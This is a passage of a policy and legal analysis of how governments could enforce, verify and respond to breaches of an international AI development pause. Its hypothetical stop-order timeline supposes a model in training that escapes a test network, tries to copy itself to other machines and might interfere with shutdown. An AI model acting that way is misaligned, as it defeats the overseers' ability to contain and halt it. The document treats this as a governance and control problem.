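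It is also doubtful that a foreigner who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an "export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that in 2016 it declined to count potential access alone as a release of a technology. Officials could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but unsettled, and thinks a control on the model's weights (its parameters) would fit the law best. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so such a control would have affected foreign employees and not ordinary users.

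No court decided the question. Legion, an American legal software company with Canadian developers, sued the US government on 23 June, claiming that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

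Even if the courts accepted the government's theory, export law would not cover a company that trained a model in Texas with American staff and showed it to nobody. A binding pause would have to stop such a project. Export controls would also do little once a developer had published a model's weights. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls work only where officials can control some physical bottleneck. Anthropic's servers were the bottleneck for Fable 5, but there is none for a model that anyone can download.

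### Other powers in American law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the US president use emergency powers to block transactions that involve a foreign interest. A wholly domestic training run would normally involve no foreign interest. The law also exempts "informational materials", and Legion argued that this exemption covered Fable's answers.

President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A future president might be able to restore the reporting duty without Congress, but stopping a run would be much harder to justify. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

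State laws give governments more information about AI developers than control over them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects certain employees who report serious risks, and fines companies up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. New York legislators voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed that ban before the law took effect. No law in California, New York or Illinois could secure a national halt, because a developer can train in another state and Congress can override state rules.

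Several bills in Congress would go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to 20 million dollars a day for defying an emergency order. It covers only systems that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to train and that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured tests. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill might not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

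The closest match to a treaty is a pair of bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They would pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Senators have also been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

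Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House accord of September is no substitute for legislation. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt certain audits. A former official who negotiated security agreements with foreign investors says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike both words from an enforceable agreement.

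The US government can also get companies to act through informal requests. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that in June OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners. A treaty partner could not safely rely on such requests, because a company can refuse them.

### Why a treaty would need an American statute

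The US Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but American courts do not enforce all of them directly. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, a right under an international convention. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

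In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Texas did not have to obey a decision of the International Court of Justice. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise of future action by the government, which judges could not enforce until Congress passed a law. It also held that the president could not turn the promise into domestic law by himself. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its international duty.

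Miotti and Wasil's draft AI treaty has each state party "undertake to prohibit" dangerous systems. An American judge would probably read "undertake" as a promise to act later, so a company could keep training while the United States broke the treaty. Drafters could write that the treaty takes direct effect in national courts, but the United States would still need a statute to create crimes and pay inspectors. Ratification normally requires two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 voted, at least 11 Republicans would have to join the Democrats.

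Congress should pass the statute before the country ratifies the treaty. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing law until October 1998. That law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, a power the convention does not give him. Congress could weaken an AI treaty in the same way.

The chemical weapons statute later reached the Supreme Court through the prosecution of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After learning that her husband had made her friend pregnant, Bond repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and front door. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received six years in prison.

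In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to overturn Bond's conviction. The majority held that Congress had not clearly meant to make an ordinary local assault a federal chemical weapons offence. Three justices thought the statute did cover her conduct, but that Congress had no constitutional power to punish it. The Court left the statute in force, and it still applies to serious cases.

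An AI statute would be easier to defend in court, because a training run that costs millions of dollars is plainly part of interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate. Congress should still state which runs it is banning, using a threshold in FLOP. It should also provide federal inspectors, since under a 1997 Supreme Court decision it cannot order the Texas police to enforce a federal programme.

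### Europe, China and Britain

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission may learn of a training run before it ends. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, obtain access to its source code. It can also require the developer to reduce serious risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

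These powers mainly control market access. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the preamble also excludes some models that a company uses only internally. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it to help design the next one without giving the Commission clear grounds to stop it. Once a model is on the market, the Commission could argue that reducing its risks requires a halt to further training, but that would be a strained reading of the text. The Act protects employees who report breaches and lets companies challenge fines at the EU's Court of Justice. It excludes military and national security projects, which member states still control, so each state would need its own law to cover them.

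China's main AI regulation, in force since August 2023, also covers services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The regulation excludes research and development that a company does not offer to the public. On paper, then, Chinese regulators have no more specific power over a private training run than the Commission has.

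In practice the Chinese government can probably stop a company faster than any of the others. In November 2020 regulators blocked the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before it was due. From July 2021 to April 2022, they approved no new video games, though they had published no rule suspending approvals. Data centre operators also need state licences. A company can sue a government agency, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and would be unlikely to overturn a decision by its leaders. The main risk for a treaty is that Beijing might choose not to use this power, and foreigners would have no public order or court file to show whether it had.

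Britain has no frontier AI law, and the government's September 2026 update on its AI plans listed no bill for one. The AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot order them to stop. Ministers can review and block takeovers of AI companies, but this power does not cover training a model.

The Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 goes further by letting ministers make regulations that prohibit activities and allow the confiscation of property in an emergency that threatens serious harm. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. The penalty for breaking them cannot exceed three months in prison. Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a court might doubt that a worrying test result from an AI model was an emergency.

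| | How it learns of large runs | Can it stop a training run? | Can it keep a model from users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State reporting laws, voluntary testing | No general power | For foreigners, on a disputed legal basis |
| European Union | Notice above 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably not before the model is on the market | Yes |
| China | Filing before public release | No specific rule, but great practical power | Yes |
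| Britain | Voluntary cooperation | Only by emergency regulation | Only by emergency regulation |

### A stop order, hour by hour

Suppose a country has passed a law granting all the powers listed above. Testers find that a model in training has escaped from a test network and tried to copy itself to other machines, and a second team reproduces the result. The treaty gives the government 24 hours to halt the run, which uses 20,000 rented chips.

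| Time | Official responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Director of the AI safety institute | Sends the evidence and a description of the model to the licensing authority |
| Hour 1 | Head of the licensing authority | Signs the order, with reasons, and serves it on the developer and the cloud company |
| Hour 2 | Duty inspector | Has the cloud company cut the cluster's outside connections and copy its logs |
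| Hour 3 | Duty inspector | Has the developer save a final copy of the model and end the job; if it refuses, the cloud company stops the machines |
| Hour 6 | Chief security inspector | Lists every copy of the weights and locks each one with a divided key |
| Hour 12 | Chief inspector, with a judge's warrant | Enters the offices and data centre, examines equipment and interviews staff |
| Hour 24 | Head of the licensing authority | Reports to the treaty body that the run has stopped |
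| Day 7 | Judge | Hears the developer's challenge |
| Day 30 | Head of the licensing authority | Extends or lifts the order, following the treaty body's decision |

In the first three hours, the inspector isolates the cluster so that the model cannot reach other systems, then lets the job save once before ending it. A running job keeps the model's parameters in the memory of thousands of chips and saves a copy only at intervals, so cutting the power immediately would destroy everything since the last save, including possible evidence. If the model seems able to interfere with these steps, losing the evidence is better than leaving the model running. Inspectors and staff should also communicate through systems that the company's AI agents cannot use.

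With a divided key, the authority holds one half and the developer the other, so neither can decrypt the weights alone. This would prevent the government from secretly taking the model for its army and the developer from resuming training at another site. The authority would have to ask foreign governments to secure any copies in their countries in the same way. It could not secure weights that the developer had already published.

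The judge should ask whether officials had credible evidence and followed the procedure, and leave the scientific judgement to the testers. The order would stay in effect until the judge ruled. A judge who lifted a valid order would put the country in breach of the treaty, so the government would need a way to appeal quickly. The developer would at least be given the reasons for the order on the first day, which Anthropic says did not happen in June.

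For a military project, the head of government would sign the order and the cleared inspector would carry it out. The judge could hear the case in secret. But the inspector's independence would matter much more, because there would be no company to challenge the order or expose a sham.

### Speech, property and surveillance

Some opponents would argue that a ban on training restricts speech. In 2000, in a case about export controls on encryption, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But courts give the government more room to restrict conduct when its reasons are unrelated to the message. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government had an interest in preserving draft cards. A limit on the size of a computation could be defended in a similar way, since it applies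 regardless of the model's intended output. MIRI's proposed research bans would be much harder to defend, because they could restrict what scientists tell each other.

Companies would also object that a halt deprives them of property. A cluster loses value every month it stands idle, and customers may have claims too. Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The best American precedent for a pause is a 2002 case in which local authorities had stopped almost all building on some plots around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that such a moratorium did not automatically entitle the owners to compensation. The government would have a weaker case if a ban lasted decades. Whatever the Constitution requires, compensating developers for mistaken orders would make officials more careful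 and companies less inclined to resist.

A government could also use a stop power for political ends. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. They had some grounds for suspicion, since officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It would help to publish criteria that apply to every developer and to bar the minister from acting without a finding from the testers.

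The force of the objection about surveillance depends heavily on how many chips a run can use before the law applies. If the law covers only runs that need tens of thousands of chips, officials can watch a few dozen large data centres and leave everyone else alone. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would bring in universities and small businesses. Cloud companies could report how much computing customers use but not what they compute, with closer checks only when the pattern resembles a forbidden run. American safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, but under a 1978 Supreme Court decision they can get one by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan. AI inspectors could work under the same rule. In China, a register of computing would give the security services another way to watch researchers, and no independent court could restrain them. A treaty could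 limit the data that governments must collect and share, but it would be very hard to stop a government from collecting more.

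## Checking that other states are enforcing the pause

A government that can stop a training run may choose not to. It could shut down its companies' projects but continue the work in a military laboratory, or announce a halt without carrying it out. Before giving up its own projects, each party to an AI treaty would want to know whether the others had actually stopped theirs.

A government can help foreign inspectors investigate a company that is deceiving it by searching the company's offices and sharing what it finds. But if the government itself is hiding the project, its officials also write the national report, and they will claim that the country is complying. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, which had no inspectors. If states relied on national reports to check a pause, they would catch some rogue companies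 but miss the secret state projects that rival governments fear most.

Two surveys therefore look for ways to verify compliance that would work against a state determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, one of them, is by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and draws on earlier research and conversations with experts. It covers three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a reported test result came from the right model. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most methods still need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology.

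Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They divide verification into checking what a state declares about its chip use and checking that it has left nothing out. They describe six "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully developed, so a cheating state would have to get past all six. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, though much of the technology has yet to be built. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their cautious optimism does not extend to a limit as low as MIRI's 16 chips.

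### Finding the chips

Checking would start with each state declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and what the chips are doing. A register would give every chip a number and record each sale and move, so a chip found in the wrong place would be evidence of cheating. However, a false declaration that matched all the other records would go undetected. States could exchange declarations immediately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks a full register needs some engineering work but no new research.

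The hardest part is accounting for chips that companies have already bought. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about ten times as many as GPT-6 Astra probably needed, although they are probably not all in one place.

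Timing a chip's responses to servers at known locations could also help to verify where it is. The response time limits how far the chip can be from each server, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of this check would cost less than $1 million over several years, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests simpler checks, such as video tours directed by an auditor or short-notice requests to send chips back. Export officials could try these methods now to learn how well they work before a treaty depends on them.

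Supply-chain records are most useful for tracking new chips. Only three firms make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Inspectors at these plants could count chips and follow them to registered data centres. Customs data can already reveal some smuggling through third countries. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working even if the treaty's compute limit falls, because it follows every chip. But tracking can't find chips sold before it began, and China would have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories.

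Analysts can search satellite images for hidden data centres without anyone's permission. They look for cooling equipment and estimate the site's power use, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how to turn such estimates into figures for computing performance. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, the power needed by 10,000 H100s. In one test, a classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller sites have cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

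Electricity records have a similar weakness. Large data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, and a small data centre is hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary businesses. A government hiding a project could also withhold the records. Neither method shows what the chips are doing. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who is using it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

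Satellites and power records are available now, but they are not enough on their own to enforce the limits in MIRI's draft treaty. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could reach the amount of training the draft bans in 23 days, and would probably go unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state actively hiding a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

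### Looking inside

Inspectors at a known site can count the chips, check them against the register and install cameras to see whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, and Ansari also rates inspections as usable now. But on a visit inspectors see only what is there that day, and they need a reason to choose the building. States also have to be willing to request an inspection, whichever body authorises it, and no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded one at short notice.

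Data centres could have full-time inspectors on site, as every US nuclear power plant has had since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for declared data centres, but inspectors can't monitor sites they don't know about.

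Inspectors inside a data centre still need a way to tell AI training from ordinary use. Ansari reports that software has identified training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the operators in those tests were not trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested it against disguised workloads. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but the company designed the counters for finding faults, and they are not secure against a dishonest owner. A secure version might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

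Other methods would suit existing chips better. External devices could record the data passing between chips. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to check that it produces the declared results. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections out of small groups of perhaps 128 chips. The groups could still send answers to customers but could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. The other methods are further from being ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying development in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

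Whistleblowers can expose a secret project of any size, as Vladimir Pasechnik did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying an American financial regulator that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper adds that asylum for whistleblowers and their families could help. Treaty inspectors could also interview researchers, and intelligence agencies could search without the other state's consent, though they may be unable to share their evidence. States could start all of this now, but a small, loyal team might still keep its project secret. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough about a project to report it.

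| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Ready in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and registers | Undeclared chips at a site, conflicting records | A consistent lie, chips sold earlier | Declarations yes, a full register not yet |
| Supply-chain records | New chips diverted on the way to a data centre | Chips already sold | Customs analysis yes, tracking every chip not yet |
| Satellites and power records | Most sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or concealed sites, what the chips are doing | Yes |
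| Inspections on request | Number and type of chips at a known site | Unsuspected sites, past activity | Yes |
| Monitoring of chip use | Training disguised as permitted work | Anything on unmonitored chips | Only with a cooperative operator |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects of any size | Small, loyal teams | Yes |

### Checking limits on research

In a 2026 paper, Scher examines 28 ways to check compliance with the research bans in MIRI's draft. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because research needs so few chips. He cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

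Even a hidden team would eventually want a big cluster, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. Inspectors could review the code for training runs at declared data centres and reject unfamiliar methods, which would stop the team from using its discoveries there. The ban would also deter people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls this speculative.

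For companies that declare their work, he favours automatic screening of code and of requests to AI models, with people reviewing only suspicious cases. This would protect trade secrets better than having foreign inspectors read everything, but someone would have to show that the screening software had checked all the code and that nobody had evaded it.

### A data centre under suspicion

Suppose state A declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s and says it only serves existing models to customers. State B sees that the site's power use has stayed almost flat for a month, although customer demand should fall at night. State B then has reason to ask state A for an explanation, but the power data is weak evidence of a violation, because the operator may fill quiet hours with other permitted work.

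B starts with the records. The site should use about 10 megawatts, so a much higher figure would suggest undeclared chips. The manufacturers can say how many chips they sold to the operator. A also provides logs showing how many hours of chip time each customer used, and B works out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run. At half its maximum speed, one H100 would take

10²⁴ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 2 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 560,000 hours,

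to reach MIRI's ban. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, so the forbidden run would take up less than 8 percent of the month. Logs that convincingly explained 90 percent of the work would therefore not clear A. For the lower limit on further training of an existing model, 10²³ FLOP, the unexplained share would have to be below 0.8 percent. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the check would be far easier, because a forbidden run would occupy the whole site for nearly eight months.

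State A could have forged the logs, so State B asks for an inspection. The inspectors count the chips, copy network records and interview engineers separately. They also check how the chips are connected, since a large training run needs fast links among many more chips than serving customers does. If the two states had already built a cluster they both trust, the inspectors could rerun a random sample of the logged jobs there.

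*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. To escape detection, forged logs would have to match the power records, the network traffic and the engineers' accounts. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. If the state being checked controls the utility, the operator and the staff, several checks could fail together.

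If doubt remains, inspectors could restrict the links between chips. Under MIRI's draft, they would switch off chips whose use they cannot verify, then confirm that the chips stay off. Switching off the chips would prevent further training but would not show whether A had already built a forbidden model. Even if A were honest, it would lose customers, so it would do better to accept permanent monitoring before anyone accused it.

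### Detection time and breakout time

Detecting a violation and responding to it must together take less time than the cheating state needs to get the capability that the treaty is meant to prevent (the breakout time). Inspectors therefore do not necessarily have to discover the violation before a run crosses the treaty's limit, as long as other states still have time to respond.

How long a secret training run would take depends heavily on the size of the hidden cluster. At half speed, 10,000 H100s would need three to five years to match the rough estimate of the computation used for GPT-6 Astra. Threefold yearly gains in efficiency could cut that to about two years. With 100,000 H100s, it would take about four to six months even without such gains. A site small enough for satellites to miss would therefore leave inspectors more time to find it, if the dangerous capability needs a run on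 Astra's scale. A state that started with a stolen or retained model could need much less time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* models a state that is six months behind the leader when a pause begins. In the main example, the state would need 12 months to catch up after breaking the agreement. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a pause between near equals clearly needs much closer monitoring.

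A state that had to build a new data centre before breaking the pause would give more warning. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site for frontier AI takes 12 months, according to Finke. A state could avoid that delay by converting an existing data centre from serving customers to training, so inspectors need to know what declared chips are being used for as well as where they are.

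If the breakout time were 4.4 months, a treaty might allow two months to notice a problem and two weeks to inspect the site, leaving a little under two months to respond. These figures are illustrative, but with a breakout time that short, inspections could not take anything like the nearly two years that inspectors needed in South Africa.

### Secrecy, sovereignty and trust

Inspectors need access to data centres, but they could use it to steal model parameters that may be worth billions of dollars, customers' private data or military work. Governments would take this risk seriously after the reports of American eavesdropping during the Iraq inspections. Scher also warns that governments could use AI verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

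Baker and colleagues would reduce these risks by limiting checks to large-scale computing and using devices that both sides have examined. The devices would analyse sensitive data without revealing it to foreign inspectors. Chips that can be disabled remotely are harder to accept, and Ansari expects many states to object if the power to disable them is concentrated in one place. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to approve each use of that power, but nobody has worked out such a scheme in detail. Ansari also thinks verification hardware need not be tamper-proof but should reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does.

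China in particular would probably see inspections designed in Washington as an attempt to contain it, especially while the United States restricts China's supply of chips. After leading American AI companies called for slower AI development in September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused their leaders of provoking confrontation. State media called the idea part of an effort to contain China, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news site relaying a Washington Post report.

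How much doubt about compliance a state accepts is a political decision. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes this point about the failed talks on banning underground nuclear tests, where the number of inspections each side proposed reflected how much uncertainty its leaders would tolerate, not seismologists' calculations. An AI treaty could end the same way, with governments banning only what they can check from outside.

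Governments that distrust each other may still be able to make a deal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and unnecessary. A pact can work, she says, if the risk of being caught cheating and the consequences are great enough that each side does better by complying. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research.

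The design of the pact also affects how much a state can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares chips that let others verify how they are used with chips that enforce agreed rules automatically. If one state secretly learned to defeat the automatic restrictions, its rival might need time to remove them from its own chips after discovering the cheating. With chips that only provide evidence, the rival could resume development sooner, so the cheating state would gain a smaller lead and have less reason to cheat.

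This argument assumes that leaders will believe the evidence. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep worrying about a secret Chinese advantage even though evaluations consistently show Chinese models behind. If so, a clean inspection report might not reassure officials in Washington, who could always suspect that China had another site. Regular access over several years would probably do more to change their minds than any single inspection.

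The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other of incidents, with no means of verification (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. Joint development would be a useful start, because neither side is likely to accept a monitoring device that the other built alone.

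## Responding when a state fails to enforce, stays out or withdraws

Once inspectors find a forbidden training run, other governments have to decide how to respond. Their options depend partly on why the run took place. The state where it happened may lack the inspectors or legal powers to stop its companies, or it may have protected the project. It may never have joined the treaty, or it may be withdrawing.

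| Case | Has it broken the treaty? | First response | Stronger response | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot enforce | Perhaps not, if it did all it reasonably could | Money, training, visiting inspectors | Other states cut off the company's chips | Foreign officials need the government's consent to work there |
| Will not enforce | Yes | A short deadline to explain and stop | Loss of benefits, countermeasures, UN sanctions | Veto in the Security Council |
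| Never joined | No | Offers of chips and technology | Refusal to trade in chips and AI services | Countermeasures require a breach |
| Leaves | Not if it follows the exit rules | Talks and inspections during the notice period | Treatment as a non-party, claims for earlier breaches | Nobody can make it stay |

A government protecting a project may claim to be unable to stop it. Offering help is an easy way to test this claim, because a government that really can't stop the project has little reason to turn foreign inspectors away.

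### Helping a state that cannot enforce

The best model for such help is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 richer countries paid into a fund that covered developing countries' cost of switching to substitutes.

In 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production the following January. The other parties restricted its CFC exports and demanded regular reports, while international donors paid to close the factories. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

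China's problem was instead that companies broke its own rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and another team later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

An AI fund could similarly pay for inspectors and monitoring equipment, and foreign chip owners could cut off machines that a weak government could not reach. But a large training run takes months, so the five-year delay that the ozone layer could tolerate would be too long. Help would have to come with a deadline of days or weeks for stopping the run.

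### Putting pressure on a state that will not

Under Article XI of MIRI's November 2025 draft, a party that suspects a violation first asks the other state to explain. That state must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If doubts remain, the Executive Council can hold closed technical sessions or call an inspection. When the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the forcible measures in Article XII.

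The timetable is fast, but the United States and China each have a veto, so the council could not find either country in violation without its agreement. If the accused country could not vote, its accuser would decide alone, so adding a few members would make the procedure fairer.

The mildest penalty is to suspend the treaty's benefits, such as voting rights, shared computing or chip deliveries. The treaty itself can authorise this, so it raises few legal difficulties.

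The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, also allows states to suspend a whole treaty after a material breach. A material breach means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, or rejecting the treaty in a way the convention does not allow. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, which a secret project to build superintelligence probably would. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

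Suspending a pause would let everyone resume the training they had considered too dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that states would retaliate partly in this way and that the result would be more dangerous for everyone. The threat of suspension might deter cheating, but carrying it out would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

Governments can usually cut aid or refuse to sell chips without breaking any obligation. To do something otherwise unlawful, such as freezing the offending government's assets, they must justify it as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission's articles allow this only in response to a breach, and only to make the state comply. A government must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measure must be proportionate and as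 reversible as possible, and it must end when the state complies. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

In 1978 France prevented the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States threatened to stop Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles as a countermeasure, and an arbitral tribunal accepted that it was entitled to do this. An AI treaty could list permitted countermeasures in advance, so that governments would not lose weeks arguing about whether a response is proportionate.

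The Security Council can authorise force or order every UN member to impose sanctions. Either decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Those five countries can therefore block action against themselves and their allies. The General Assembly can condemn a state protected by a veto, but cannot impose sanctions on it.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

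North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. The inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

Article X of the treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. The crisis continued, and in 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon, though it feared a war in which North Korean artillery would hit Seoul.

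In a deal that October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under inspection in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. The fuel deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the year.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. It claimed to have already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. As Finke notes, many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council in February, but the council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017 despite increasingly severe sanctions.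 In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

Scher (2025) observes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that most states have avoided funding the North Korean nuclear programme. Sanctions probably made the programme slower and more expensive. But the UN Security Council imposed them more than three and a half years after North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when it already had a bomb. An AI treaty would need penalties that begin when a state expels inspectors, without waiting for proof of what it has built.

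### Force and MIRI's "Protective Actions"

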